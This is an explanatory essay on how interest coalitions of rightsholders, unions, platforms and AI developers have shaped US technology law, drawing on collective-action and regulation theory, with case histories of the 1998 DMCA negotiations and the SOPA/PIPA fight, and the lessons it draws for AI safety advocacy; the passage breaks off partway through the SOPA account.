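# How Organised Interest Coalitions Have Shaped Technology Regulation, and What That Implies for AI Safety Politics

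## How interest coalitions influence regulation

An interest coalition is a set of organisations that coordinate to change or block a policy, even if their reasons differ. Members can include companies, trade associations, labour unions and campaign groups. Since the late 1990s, such coalitions have influenced many of the main laws on digital technology in the United States and Europe, including laws on online copyright, websites' responsibility for what their users post and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

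AI safety advocates seek rules chiefly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. They came late to coalition politics and disagree about whether to ally with film studios, record labels, unions or some technology companies. Earlier fights over technology regulation are relevant to that choice, and a few ideas from economics and political science make those fights much easier to understand.

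### Who organises, and what they ask for

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and would all gain. Until the 1960s, most scholars had assumed that they would. A tariff or a tax break benefits every member of the group that wanted it, including those who did nothing to get it. In a large group, one person's effort also barely changes the odds of success. So each member has good reason to leave the work to the others, which economists call free riding.

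Suppose a proposed rule would take $1 from each of 100 million users of an online service and give $10 million to each of ten firms, so that the users' total loss equals the firms' total gain. Spending $500,000 on lobbyists is worthwhile for a firm if it raises the chance of passage by more than five percentage points. If writing to a legislator takes a user fifty cents' worth of time, it is worthwhile only if the letter raises the chance of defeat by more than fifty points, which no single letter does. If each user stood to lose $3 instead, the users' total loss would be three times the firms' gain, but a letter would still have to raise the chance of defeat by about seventeen points, so none of the users would write.

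The ten firms also have a free-rider problem, but a milder one. Each firm gets a tenth of whatever its lobbying wins for the industry, whereas in a group of a million, as Olson put it in the encyclopedia entry *collective action* (2008), each member would get a millionth. Ten firms can also watch one another and bargain. If one is much bigger than the rest, it may pay for most of the lobbying while the others free-ride. Trade associations tend to be about this size. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 of which had fewer than twenty members.

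Large groups do sometimes organise, using what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward or penalise individual members depending on whether they contribute. Some unions have made membership a condition of employment, and medical associations offer journals, insurance and referrals. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed have no comparable incentives and mostly lack effective organisation.

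Business does not always win. Olson thought single industries had outsized power over issues specific to them, while business as a whole had the same trouble organising as any other large group. The National Association of Manufacturers, in practice a handful of very large firms, failed to stop measures it opposed, and some observers regarded its support for a bill as a "kiss of death". Several of the technology fights set one industry against another, so both sides had the advantages of small, rich groups.

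In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that organised industries often ask for regulation. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He listed four things that industries seek from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and price-fixing. Cash is usually the least attractive because newcomers will crowd in to share it, while limits on entry keep the gains with existing firms. Stigler observed that the American aviation regulator had not let a single new trunk airline start up since its creation in 1938.

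In return, the industry gives a political party the votes and resources it needs. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries makes enemies of all ten, and they have the money and motive to oppose her. She doesn't gain enough votes to make up for this, since hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of oil import quotas.

Stigler's best illustration is the regulation of trucks. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways, and every American state limited their size and weight. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so trucks threatened the railways less), and where the highways were good. Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and at 14,000 if it served only one and so did not compete with the railway. Across the states, the three factors accounted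 for about half of the variation in the weight limit for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent support for the idea that regulation follows organised interests, here farmers as well as railways, though other causes may explain much of the variation.

People now associate the phrase "regulatory capture" with Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation", but he never used it there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. According to a ProMarket reassessment fifty years after the article appeared, its most famous line claims too much, though Stigler did qualify it. He conceded that some regulation plainly burdens the industry it covers, that a large industry does not get everything it wants, and that politics gives powerful outsiders a say in an industry's affairs.

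### Costs, benefits and unlikely partners

If the concentrated interest always won, nobody could explain laws that impose heavy costs on a rich industry for the good of everyone else. Such laws exist. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed to the American car safety legislation of the 1960s, which passed over the objections of well-organised businesses. He proposed sorting policies by whether their costs and their benefits fall on a few people or on many. A textbook chapter, *The Study of American Government* (2017), sets out the resulting table with examples:

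| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest group politics: a law making employers give 60 days' notice of plant closures, with unions for it and firms against | Client politics: farm price supports, which consumers pay for without noticing |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: making oil and chemical companies pay to clean up toxic waste | Majoritarian politics: Social Security pensions, which nearly everyone pays for and nearly everyone draws |

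Olson's ten firms and 100 million users belong in the client cell. In the entrepreneurial cell, by contrast, a policy would benefit many people at the expense of a few. By Olson's logic the many should lose there, because the few have a strong reason to fight. They lose less often than expected, for two reasons. Sometimes a legislator, official or campaigner (the "entrepreneur") takes up the cause of people who have not organised. Sometimes an event prompts action. After toxic waste from the Love Canal dump near Buffalo, New York, seeped into people's backyards and drove them from their homes in the late 1970s, Congress created the Superfund clean-up programme in 1980.

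Laws made this way tend to reflect the needs of the campaign as much as any analysis of the problem. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) relays Wilson's point that such bills rely on moral appeal, usually against a villain, and that a sponsor who compromises gives up what mobilised support. Sponsors therefore have little incentive to look for a formula that all the affected parties could accept.

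The table sorts policies by perceived costs and benefits, so any fight is partly over who the public thinks will bear the costs. Car makers, for example, appear to bear the cost of emissions controls until buyers notice the price. A bill's cell in the table also does not determine who wins. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching text on political analysis, objects that the spread of costs and benefits is itself a product of politics. Its own version of the table sorts issues by whether each side has organised. It also advises anyone stuck in an unfavourable cell to try to move the issue into a better one, which it calls "judo politics".

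One way for an interest group to influence regulation is to ally with a group that wants the same rule for different reasons. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described working for a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. He named his explanation after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition. Each group benefits from the other's support, because the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote yes and the bootleggers have a financial stake in the result. Yandle thought the most successful coalitions of this kind form around a real public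 concern, and that the rules they produce are hard to repeal.

The two partners can support the same law without agreeing on much else or ever meeting. The labels do not show who is sincere, since a company can profit from a rule and also believe in it. The partners' interests differ over how the law is designed. A Sunday closing law with vigorous policing of illegal sales would suit the Baptists better but ruin the bootleggers. If the partner that provides the money also drafts the law, it is likely to close the bars but contain little about illegal sales.

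### Public attention

Pepper Culpepper's *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), which sums up a book on the rules for corporate control in Europe and Japan, argues that the more the public cares about an issue, the less disproportionate influence managers' organisations have over its rules. Political scientists call this public attention salience. When salience is low, as with the fine print of takeover law, politicians leave the rules to expert committees that include companies, and few outsiders know enough to object. The companies' expertise counts for less once politicians think voters are watching.

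The public can follow only a few issues at once, so most rules get little public attention while they are being made. Groups without much money therefore rely mainly on press coverage to influence regulation, and getting that coverage is a large part of the contest.

*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) revisits the theory and qualifies it in ways that matter for technology. Public attention does not always hurt business. Swiss companies lost high-profile referendums on immigration and executive pay, but a united business community helped defeat an inheritance tax by arguing that it would kill small and medium-sized firms. Unions can benefit from quiet politics too, as Denmark's dominant unions do. The largest technology companies increasingly act alone instead of through associations, which gives governments a chance to play firms off against each other. Media companies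 also have their own interests in what the public hears about. This is even more true of platforms, the companies that host, carry or index what other people post online, because they can put their case directly to their users during a regulatory fight.

A coalition can campaign publicly and then work out of public view. A public campaign may get a bill through the legislature, after which a few specialists settle the definitions, thresholds and exemptions.

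### Four recurring parties

Rightsholders, chiefly studios, record labels and publishers, own copyright or rights in a person's voice and likeness. They want to control copying and be paid for it. The big ones are few and have large sums at stake, so they come close to Olson's model of a group that organises easily. They bring money and lawyers, and famous performers can help them win public sympathy. Individual artists are numerous, often poorly paid, and sometimes at odds with the company that owns their work; for example, a deal that pays a record label for its catalogue may not pay the singer.

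Unions want to protect jobs and pay and to have a say in how employers bring in new machinery. They bring members, votes and the ability to stop work. They can also get much of what they want by contract, without any law. That makes them strong, but it makes them uncertain partners in a legislative campaign, because an employer can offer a side deal: a settlement that gives one member of a coalition what it wanted and so removes its reason to keep fighting. (Any of the four can take one. Unions simply have the bargaining table already set up.)

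Technology companies try to influence regulation as platforms, as AI developers, or as both. Platforms want to avoid liability for their users' posts. AI developers, which train the most capable AI models, want data to train on, freedom to release what they build, and in many cases one set of national rules instead of fifty sets of state rules. Technology companies bring expertise that legislators lack and more money than anyone else. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. (A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) Companies do not all want the same rules, partly because a developer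 that already pays for extensive safety tests loses little from a law requiring them, and gains if the law makes a lower-cost rival do the same.

Different AI safety advocates want mandatory testing, disclosure, limits on the most dangerous systems, or a halt to their development. Their main asset is expertise. According to Transformer, the movement has worked mostly from the inside, through jobs at AI developers, in government and at think tanks, and it influenced the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration then rescinded. The movement has few members to mobilise and no natural voting bloc. In Yandle's terms, the advocates look like Baptists, though they have institutional interests too. Many work for the companies they want to restrain, and critics worry that their presence gives those companies an unearned reputation for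 safety.

### AI safety in Wilson's table

Rules against catastrophic AI risk appear to belong in the entrepreneurial cell, because a handful of developers would bear most of the direct cost and everyone would share the benefit. Everyone also benefits from clean air, but people can see smog, whereas an AI safety law lowers the probability of something that has not happened. If the law works, nobody will be able to point to the disaster it prevented. The people it would save do not know who they are. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* raises this difficulty about "future victims of gun violence", who cannot organise for that reason. Some of the people an AI safety law would save live in countries with no vote on the matter, and if the harm is human extinction, most of them are not yet born. By contrast, a novelist whose books went into a training set, or a driver whose employer is buying driverless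 trucks, can easily see what is at stake.

Large stakes do not fix this. If a law cut each American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million, and a life is valued at $10 million, the law would be worth $10 per person, ten times the loss in the earlier example, and over $3 billion for the country. Yet each person would still have little reason to spend time writing a letter that will not decide the vote. Broad approval is therefore weak evidence of political strength. Transformer cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 72% of the public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, but this does not show that they would campaign for such laws.

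Olson allowed an exception in a footnote about utopian movements. Someone who expects an incalculably large benefit may rationally contribute even in a huge group, because a tiny increase in the chance of getting it can justify the contribution. He doubted that this was the best way to explain such movements, but it fits people who believe AI could end humanity. The movement that exists is also roughly what we would expect from this reasoning, with a few very committed people and a large public that mildly agrees with them.

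Opponents dispute this placement on two grounds. The first is that the costs are diffuse too, since they include slower medical progress, higher prices and ground lost to China. If voters come to believe that, the issue moves towards majoritarian politics. The second is Stigler's argument that costly rules may keep out small competitors. In that case, the big developers are the clients, and the safety advocates are the Baptists who give them moral cover. The strength of this argument depends on the bill. A licence required of every developer is the kind of entry barrier Stigler had in mind, but his theory gives the few largest companies little reason to want a duty that falls only on them.

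Allies with concentrated stakes, such as studios or unions, could move AI safety into interest group politics, where both sides are organised and safety advocates have better odds. But those allies would organise around their own interests, such as payment for training data or a clause on job losses, and winning these would not by itself make a dangerous system safer.

### Three legal terms

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", conflicting state law, and Congress can decide how much room to leave the states. "Floor" preemption sets a national minimum and lets states keep stricter laws, while "ceiling" preemption overrides the stricter laws too. A company that would otherwise have to lobby fifty legislatures has reason to prefer a ceiling, particularly a low one. Groups with more influence in state capitals than in Washington have the opposite preference.

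Fair use is the doctrine in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's permission or payment. Judges decide each case by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the work's market. The law has no fixed list of permitted uses, so a new technology can be in use for years before anyone knows whether it is lawful. Training AI models on copyrighted text, images and music has raised the question again.

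Intermediary liability is a service's legal responsibility for what its users post. A legislature can make the service fully responsible, which pushes it to screen everything or host very little. It can grant near-total immunity, as section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 did for many kinds of claim. Or it can offer a safe harbour, which protects the service only while it meets set conditions, such as removing material after a complaint. Section 230 did not change intellectual property law, so the United States still had to choose among these options for copyright.

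## The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998: a law negotiated between industries

For copyright, Congress chose a safe harbour, which it wrote into the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The act, which President Clinton signed on 28 October 1998, also bans breaking the digital locks that rightsholders put on films, music and software. Telecommunications companies wanted the safe harbour, while studios, record labels and software firms wanted the ban. Members of Congress refused to pass one without the other and left the two camps to settle most of the terms.

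### Copyright law as a bargain

Congress had been making copyright law this way for most of the century. Jessica Litman's *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change* (1989) traces the practice to the Copyright Act of 1909, which began as a draft by industry representatives. The next general revision, in 1976, took twenty-one years of talks. The negotiators agreed to give copyright owners broad rights, even over uses not yet invented, and to give each industry in the talks a narrow exemption that fitted its needs. An industry that emerged later had no exemption and soon came into conflict with the owners' rights.

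*Digital Copyright* (Litman, 2006) explains why the exemptions are so narrow. Suppose libraries ask for permission to copy articles for their readers. Publishers agree, provided that only libraries can do it, in certain circumstances, with one copy per reader. The libraries then have what they wanted and no reason to hold out for wording that would also help a copy shop. Broadcasters and record companies strike similar deals, and the statute gets longer and harder for newcomers to work under. Stigler listed control over entry among the things industries seek from the state. Here the incumbents get some of it without asking, because their future rivals take no part in the negotiations.

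Legislators had reasons to like the arrangement, because they found the subject technical and a bill the industries had already agreed on spared them from choosing between lobbies. Litman also came to suspect that many of them offered to broker deals to attract some of the industries' lobbying money.

Everyone bargains from the current law, so each side gains by claiming that the law already favours it. If internet providers are already liable for whatever their customers copy, they will have to concede something to get an exemption.

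### From the Green Paper to Geneva

In 1993 the Clinton administration set up a task force on the coming "information superhighway". Bruce Lehman, the Commissioner of Patents, ran its group on intellectual property. He had earlier represented the software industry on copyright. His group published a draft report, the Green Paper, in July 1994 and a final White Paper in September 1995. Both rested on a prediction that copyright owners would keep their work off the network unless they had much more control over it. The prediction soon proved wrong, as newspapers and broadcasters were putting their material on the web well before the DMCA passed.

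The group's boldest claim was that loading a file into a computer's memory could infringe copyright. A computer has to copy a file into memory to display it, and a few courts had treated such copies as infringement in disputes between computer companies and independent repair firms. Lehman's group applied the idea to everything digital. Suppose a student in Ohio opens a web page that contains an unlicensed photograph, and the data pass through machines in Chicago and Denver. Under the group's interpretation, the student and the operators of both machines have all made infringing copies, although none of them knew about the photograph. Anyone who ran a network now needed an exemption. Litman thinks this threat persuaded many companies to accept the rightsholders' wider plan in exchange for an exemption.

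The bills that followed the White Paper were only about a thousand words long. They would have banned any device made to get round a digital lock, even one with legitimate uses. Lehman expected them to pass by spring, but libraries, scholars, electronics makers and internet companies organised against them. The telephone companies would not let the bills advance without relief from liability for what their customers posted. The Church of Scientology had already sued several internet providers whose customers had posted its secret documents. By the summer of 1996 the bills had stalled.

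Lehman then tried to get the same rules by treaty. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, was holding a conference in Geneva that December, and he reasoned that if the United States signed a treaty containing his proposals, Congress would have to carry them out. The delegates dropped the clause on temporary copies and weakened the one on digital locks, so that countries only had to offer effective remedies against people who broke a lock to do something that neither the author nor the law allowed. According to Litman, American law arguably met this standard already. Lehman nonetheless told Congress that other countries would not act against piracy until the United States set an example, and rightsholders used the treaty to push for a much broader ban.

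### What the industries agreed

Members of Congress urged the rightsholders and the telecommunications companies to find a solution both could accept, and Representative Bob Goodlatte led the sessions (Litman 2020, *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act at 22*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee). The rightsholders conceded that no court had held a provider liable for unknowingly carrying an infringing file, but they wanted to keep the threat of liability because it gave providers a reason to help find and block pirated material. The providers replied that they had no way of knowing who had licensed what. A witness for the telephone companies asked senators to imagine Paul McCartney demanding that a provider take down "Yesterday", and Michael Jackson calling half an hour later to say he had sold the rights to America Online.

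After more than three months of intensive bargaining, the two sides reached a deal, which became section 512 of the copyright statute. It covers companies that transmit data, keep temporary copies to speed up delivery, host users' files or run search tools. For a company that hosts files, the procedure (called notice and takedown) works as follows:

1. A rightsholder finds a file and sends the host a notice. The sender swears that it has authority to act for the copyright owner, and states a good-faith belief that the file infringes.
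2. The host promptly blocks the file. It does not have to decide whether the complaint is correct.
3. The host tells the user, who can send back a counter-notice swearing that the complaint was a mistake.
4. If the user does so, the host restores the file unless the complainant goes to court.

A host that follows these steps is protected from liability to both the complainant and the user, even if the complaint was baseless. It does not have to search its system for infringing files, though it cannot ignore those it knows about. Hosts have an incentive to remove material, because a user's video might earn them a few cents, while leaving it up after a complaint risks a lawsuit. The counter-notice is in the law because Senator John Ashcroft insisted on a way for users to contest removals.

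Section 1201, which bans breaking digital locks, treats locks that control access differently from locks that control copying. Breaking an access lock is illegal whatever the purpose, apart from some narrow exceptions. An individual may break a copying lock for a lawful reason, such as fair use, but nobody may supply a tool for doing it. In practice, only skilled programmers can use this permission.

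Rightsholders compared an access lock to a front door. Fair use lets a critic quote a book, they said, but it does not let him break into the author's house to get a copy. Litman objects that property law gives a homeowner the right to keep strangers out, whereas copyright had never let a publisher control who reads a book it has sold. In her view, the comparison assumes the right that the publishers were asking Congress to create.

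The serious talks included rightsholders, telephone companies, internet providers, broadcasters, electronics and computer makers, and libraries. Consumer and civil liberties groups had objected early and loudly but were not invited. At one point in the talks on providers' liability, a congressional aide suggested protecting individuals who unknowingly viewed infringing material. Neither side thought this was a good idea. The providers were getting their own protection, and no one in the talks represented those individuals.

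The Senate passed the bill 99–0. In the House, the electronics lobby persuaded the Commerce Committee to claim partial jurisdiction over it, and members there pressed for a fair use exception. Rightsholders refused, betting that their allies in Congress would strip out any amendment they disliked. On the last night of talks, they and the libraries agreed instead that officials would periodically review the ban on circumvention and exempt particular kinds of work. By October, the thousand-word proposal of 1995 had grown to nearly thirty thousand words. Mitch Glazier, the House lawyer who had put together that chamber's final version, left soon afterwards to lobby for the Recording Industry Association of America.

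### The Digital Future Coalition

Peter Jaszi, a law professor at American University in Washington, had started organising against the White Paper within weeks of its release. Adam Eisgrau, a lobbyist for the American Library Association, told him that Congress regularly ignored non-profit groups and would listen only if businesses objected too. So Jaszi invited non-profit groups and businesses to a meeting in the autumn of 1995, and they formed the Digital Future Coalition that afternoon.

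*Information Activism in the First Digital Copyright Decade* (Bello and Aufderheide, 2020) reports that the coalition had 42 member organisations at its peak. The members listed were library associations, scholarly societies, teachers' and consumer groups, and only three trade groups. One of these was the Home Recording Rights Coalition, which electronics makers had founded in 1981 to defend the video recorder against the film studios. Telephone companies and internet providers allied with the coalition through a group of their own.

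The partners wanted some of the same things, since fair use protected library copying, home taping and taking apart a rival's software to build a compatible product. They campaigned for "balance" in copyright and issued statements only by unanimous consent. They also formed the kind of alliance Yandle described. The electronics makers brought experienced lobbyists, and the librarians brought respectability and a presence in every congressional district. Prue Adler, who represented the research libraries, said they knew they were giving "cover" to industry. Jamie Love, a consumer advocate, was uneasy about how many decisions the companies seemed to be making.

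Everyone expected the coalition's members to make separate deals eventually. The telephone companies and internet providers, the only members strong enough to stop the bill, won their safe harbour in April 1998 and stopped working with the coalition. Robert Schwartz, a lawyer for the electronics makers, told Bello and Aufderheide that the ban on breaking locks would not have passed without the safe harbour. The electronics makers, tired of two decades of lawsuits, accepted a clause that spared them from redesigning their products for every new lock. Software companies got a narrow exemption for making compatible programs.

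The public-interest members then had to bargain with much less help. In 1998 only ten members contributed money, and the companies moved their lawyers and staff to their own negotiations. For the first time, the companies met the publishers' side behind closed doors without the non-profits. Libraries received permission to break a lock to decide whether to buy the work behind it, which they had not asked for and did not want. Litman points out that the clause implied that ordinary readers had no right to browse. Arnold Lutzker, who represented the libraries and the coalition, improvised the periodic review of exemptions on the final night of talks, after failing to get fair use into the bill.

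Eisgrau said later that he never felt betrayed, and would have been upset only if a departing member had also worked against the coalition. By Litman's account, some of the companies came close to doing so, because they had to support the bill to get a carve-out. A side deal could therefore add a supporter of the bill as well as remove an opponent.

### The dispute over what it won

Litman concludes that the coalition failed to win "any concessions of substance". She thinks the final law was worse than the 1995 bill that the coalition had helped to stop. That bill listed no exceptions, so a judge could have assumed that general ones such as fair use still applied. The final law listed many narrow exceptions, so a judge was more likely to conclude that there were no others.

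Bello and Aufderheide compare the law with what Lehman had wanted, and rate the coalition much higher. They used the coalition's archive of emails, meeting notes and papers leaked from the other side, and interviewed twelve of its leading figures, three representatives of rightsholder groups, two people from later organisations, and Lehman himself. Most of the interviewees were therefore judging their own work some twenty years later, and those quoted by name could check their quotations first. Aufderheide has also written a book with Jaszi, and she and Bello both worked at his university. The archive helps to offset these problems because its emails were written at the time. Litman was not neutral either, as she was one of the law professors who helped to start the opposition. She published her verdict in 2001, after only one round of exemptions.

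The coalition's strongest claim concerns databases. American copyright does not protect bare facts. In the spring of 1998, however, the House passed a bill creating a new right in collections of data, and that summer it added the bill to the DMCA. Coalition members looked for businesses that the new right would hurt, and found newspapers and magazines that would have had to pay sports leagues for statistics, and financial firms such as Bloomberg that bought data in bulk. Yahoo and eventually the Chamber of Commerce also joined the opposition. Jonathan Band, a lawyer for computer companies, persuaded the equipment makers, who had thought they were finished, to fight this provision too. The final law did not include the database right.

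Bello and Aufderheide say that this victory could not have happened without the coalition. Their claim is hard to establish. Mark Davison, a legal scholar they quote, credits established scientific and educational lobbies such as the National Research Council. They reply that two scholars with ties to the coalition had shaped the Council's position. The coalition clearly helped, at least. The victory was worth having, because the European Community created a database right in 1996 and later official evaluations found no discernible effect on the number of databases produced.

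The evidence that the coalition influenced the Geneva treaty is weaker. Seth Greenstein, who represented both the coalition and the electronics makers there, built support among delegations from smaller countries, and the treaty's preamble included the word "balance". But telephone companies and developing countries also opposed Lehman's draft, and Congress later passed a broader ban on breaking digital locks than the treaty required.

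Some evidence comes from the coalition's opponents. In 1998 Patricia Schroeder, who led the publishers' association, warned its members that the legislation was "on life support" and blamed the libraries, though she had a reason to alarm the members. Some of the coalition's former members also stayed in contact and later worked together against the Stop Online Piracy Act, which failed in 2012.

The database fight alone makes "no concessions of substance" look too harsh. Litman's account of who had power holds up better. The companies that could stop the bill got a general protection written for their business, while the libraries got a procedure for asking permission. On databases, the public-interest groups won when companies with a financial stake again sided with them.

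### How the law worked out

By 2020, Litman regarded the safe harbours as vital to services such as email, cloud storage and Twitter, which could not check every file before carrying it. Notice and takedown had worked well for years because it was much faster and cheaper than a lawsuit. Its designers had imagined employees reading each complaint. As the volume grew, large rightsholders and platforms automated the job with software that made many mistakes, because it could not reliably recognise fair use or tell whether someone had permission. When the media company Viacom sued YouTube over infringing clips, some of them had been uploaded by Viacom's own employees as publicity. Small services and independent artists could not afford such software.

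Many rightsholders think they gave away too much. Lehman told Bello and Aufderheide that individual creators had ended up with no power, because anyone could steal their work. Record labels have argued that the safe harbours let platforms pay too little for music, since a platform that doesn't like the price of a licence can rely on the takedown procedure instead. Litman attributes the low payments to the platforms' market power, which she says changes to copyright law will not fix.

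The ban on breaking locks, which rightsholders had asked for, gave them less than they had hoped. Litman judges its extra deterrent effect negligible, because lock-breaking tools are easy to find and a single unlocked copy can supply everyone who wants one. She is a long-standing critic of the ban, and nobody can count the copies it prevented, but some rightsholders have dropped locks as not worth the cost, which supports her view. Others held back their work while they waited for better locks, and sued start-ups that offered music or video online. By the time they entered the market with clumsy services of their own, Apple, Amazon and Google were well on their way to dominating it.

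Every three years, people who use copyrighted works can ask the Librarian of Congress for an exemption that lets them break access locks on a particular class of work, if they show that the ban is hindering a lawful use. The first round, in 2000, produced only two exemptions, one for lists of websites blocked by filtering software and one for literary works whose locks had malfunctioned. By Bello and Aufderheide's count, the 2018 round produced one new exemption, expanded five and renewed four, though they warn that exemptions are hard to count because the Librarian often merges them. Film-makers, teachers, security researchers and independent car repairers have all won exemptions.

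An exemption lasts only three years. The Copyright Office has simplified renewal where nobody seriously objects, but users must still apply. The Librarian also cannot exempt the sale of tools for breaking digital locks. Readers with print disabilities have repeatedly won permission to break locks that stop their reading software from working, but selling them a product that breaks those locks is still illegal. Bello and Aufderheide cite a survey that found many people did not know they might qualify for an exemption.

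Because so many products now contain software, the ban also reaches well beyond films and music. Makers of garage-door openers, printer cartridges and coffee machines have tried to use it against companies selling compatible products. Appeals courts ruled against the door-opener and cartridge makers in 2004, but a small rival must still be able to pay for its legal defence. Manufacturers of vehicles and medical devices have opposed exemptions that would let other people repair their products. Litman told the Senate that the owner of a broken tractor should not have to petition the Librarian of Congress before fixing it.

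Repair businesses and their customers have used Lutzker's clause heavily. In the 2015 round, the repair company iFixit and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, organised a campaign that brought in more than 40,000 comments. By 2020 the Repair Association, which lobbies for the right to repair, had about 30 non-profits and 20 companies as members. Many of its first members had met at the exemption hearings.

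## The Stop Online Piracy Act: how a copyright coalition lost

Notice and takedown helps a rightsholder only if the company holding the file is subject to American courts. Operators of foreign sites could ignore the notices, so by 2010 studios and record labels wanted a way to cut those sites off from American visitors and money. Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch introduced the first bill for this purpose in September 2010. Leahy introduced its successor, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), in May 2011, and Representative Lamar Smith introduced a broader House version, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), that October. Both bills had strong bipartisan support. Congress shelved them in January 2012, two days after Wikipedia and thousands of other websites blacked out their pages in protest.

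### What the bills would have done

Under SOPA, the Attorney General could ask a court for an order against a foreign site that committed or facilitated piracy, and then serve it on American companies that dealt with the site. Copyhype (2011), a blog on copyright law, went through what each kind of company would have had to do:

- An internet provider had to keep its subscribers from reaching the site, which included not translating the site's name into its numerical address.
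- A search engine had to stop showing direct links to the site.
- A payment company had to stop transactions between the site and American customers.

Advertising networks would also have had to drop the site, and unauthorised streaming would have carried up to five years in prison, according to Stanford's WILMap summary, *Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) of 2011, H.R. 3261*. PIPA would have let rightsholders themselves sue any site "dedicated to" infringement, American or foreign, as the Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting* explains. SOPA would also have given payment companies, domain registrars and others legal immunity if they voluntarily acted against an accused site. With that immunity, a payment company would have had little reason to keep serving a small site that a large studio had accused, because even if the accusation were false, the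 company would lose only one customer, who could not sue.

Blocking a domain name cuts off everything on the site, including lawful material, whereas a takedown notice removes one file. Engineers also objected that blocking would undermine the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses and works because a name leads to the same place wherever the user is. If American providers had to stop answering requests for certain names, they argued, some users would switch to foreign name servers, and there would no longer be one system everyone could rely on. In September 2010, 87 internet engineers warned the Senate Judiciary Committee that the first bill risked fragmenting the system in this way.

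### The supporters and their money

Film studios, record labels and television companies led the coalition for the bills. The US Chamber of Commerce, the biggest lobbying spender in Washington, also backed the bills. On the day Smith introduced SOPA, six unions representing actors, musicians, directors, film crews and drivers issued a joint statement of support. Unions, studios and television networks also campaigned together through a group called Creative America. Internet providers had bargained against the rightsholders in the 1998 negotiations, but by 2011 Comcast, one of the largest providers, controlled NBC Universal and lobbied for the bills.

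The supporters talked about jobs, and the Chamber said piracy cost $58 billion a year and more than 370,000 jobs. Its campaigners kept film stars away from Congress because, one of them told the Associated Press, stars would have made the bills look like a favour to Hollywood (Fram, 2012, *Online companies win piracy fight*).

Passage looked likely. SOPA had 31 cosponsors, 16 Democrats and 15 Republicans, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved both the 2010 bill and PIPA. Rightsholders had won most of their recent fights in Congress, including one over a 2008 law that funded more criminal enforcement of copyright. Few voters had heard of the bills. Media Matters' *How Much Did Media Companies Spend Lobbying On SOPA And PIPA?* found that television news largely ignored them in the autumn of 2011, while the networks' parent companies were lobbying on the bills. These conditions were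 close to the low salience under which Culpepper expects business to do best.

The supporters had more money by most measures, though not by all of them:

| Measure | Supporting side | Opposing side |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign contributions to senators, July 2005 to June 2011 | $14.4 million (entertainment) | $2.0 million (internet) |
| Campaign contributions to SOPA's 32 sponsors, January 2009 to June 2011 | $1.98 million (entertainment) | $0.52 million (software and internet) |
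| Total lobbying, on all issues, by groups that lobbied on PIPA | at least $64 million | at least $12.8 million |
| Lobbyists hired to work on the two bills | 241 (television, music and film) | 246 (computer and internet) |

The contribution figures come from MapLight, a group that tracks money in politics. They are the most reliable of these because they cover stated periods and named industries, but they do not show that the money bought support. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who opposed SOPA, told LAist that donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

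The lobbying total, from ThinkProgress' *CHART*, is much rougher because American companies do not have to report how much they spend on a particular bill or which side they take. ThinkProgress counted Visa and American Express as opponents, while CNNMoney's *Millions in SOPA lobbying bucks gone to waste* (2012) counted them as supporters. The choice of organisations matters even more. Fram compared the Chamber's $46 million over nine months of 2011 with Google's $5.9 million, which made the opponents look badly outspent. Lee Drutman, in the Sunlight Foundation's *How SOPA and PIPA did and didn’t change how Washington lobbying works* (2012), compared $1.3 million from the film studios' association with $7.1 million from Google over the same months (a higher figure for Google than Fram's), and called the story of David and Goliath "mostly a myth". All of these sums covered every issue the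 organisation worked on, and Google was also facing antitrust accusations.

The bills' opponents had less campaign money, but they included established companies and had about as many lobbyists working on the bills as the entertainment industry did. Two organised industries were already fighting over the bills before most of the public joined in.

### From a Senate hold to the blackout

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon kept the bills from a quick vote by placing a hold on the first bill in November 2010 and another on PIPA in May 2011. A hold is a senator's notice that he will object to taking up a bill, which forces its sponsors to spend floor time and find sixty votes to overcome the objection. The first hold killed that year's bill, and together the two holds gave the opposition more than a year to grow.

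In 2010 the opponents were mostly technology news sites and campaign groups. CNET, Wired and Techdirt criticised that year's bill on the day it became public. The Electronic Frontier Foundation publicised the engineers' letter, and Demand Progress, a left-leaning group, gathered more than 300,000 signatures. On the right, the consultant Patrick Ruffini started the campaign Don't Censor the Net and worked with Demand Progress throughout. Venture capitalists told Congress in a June 2011 letter that PIPA would endanger new companies.

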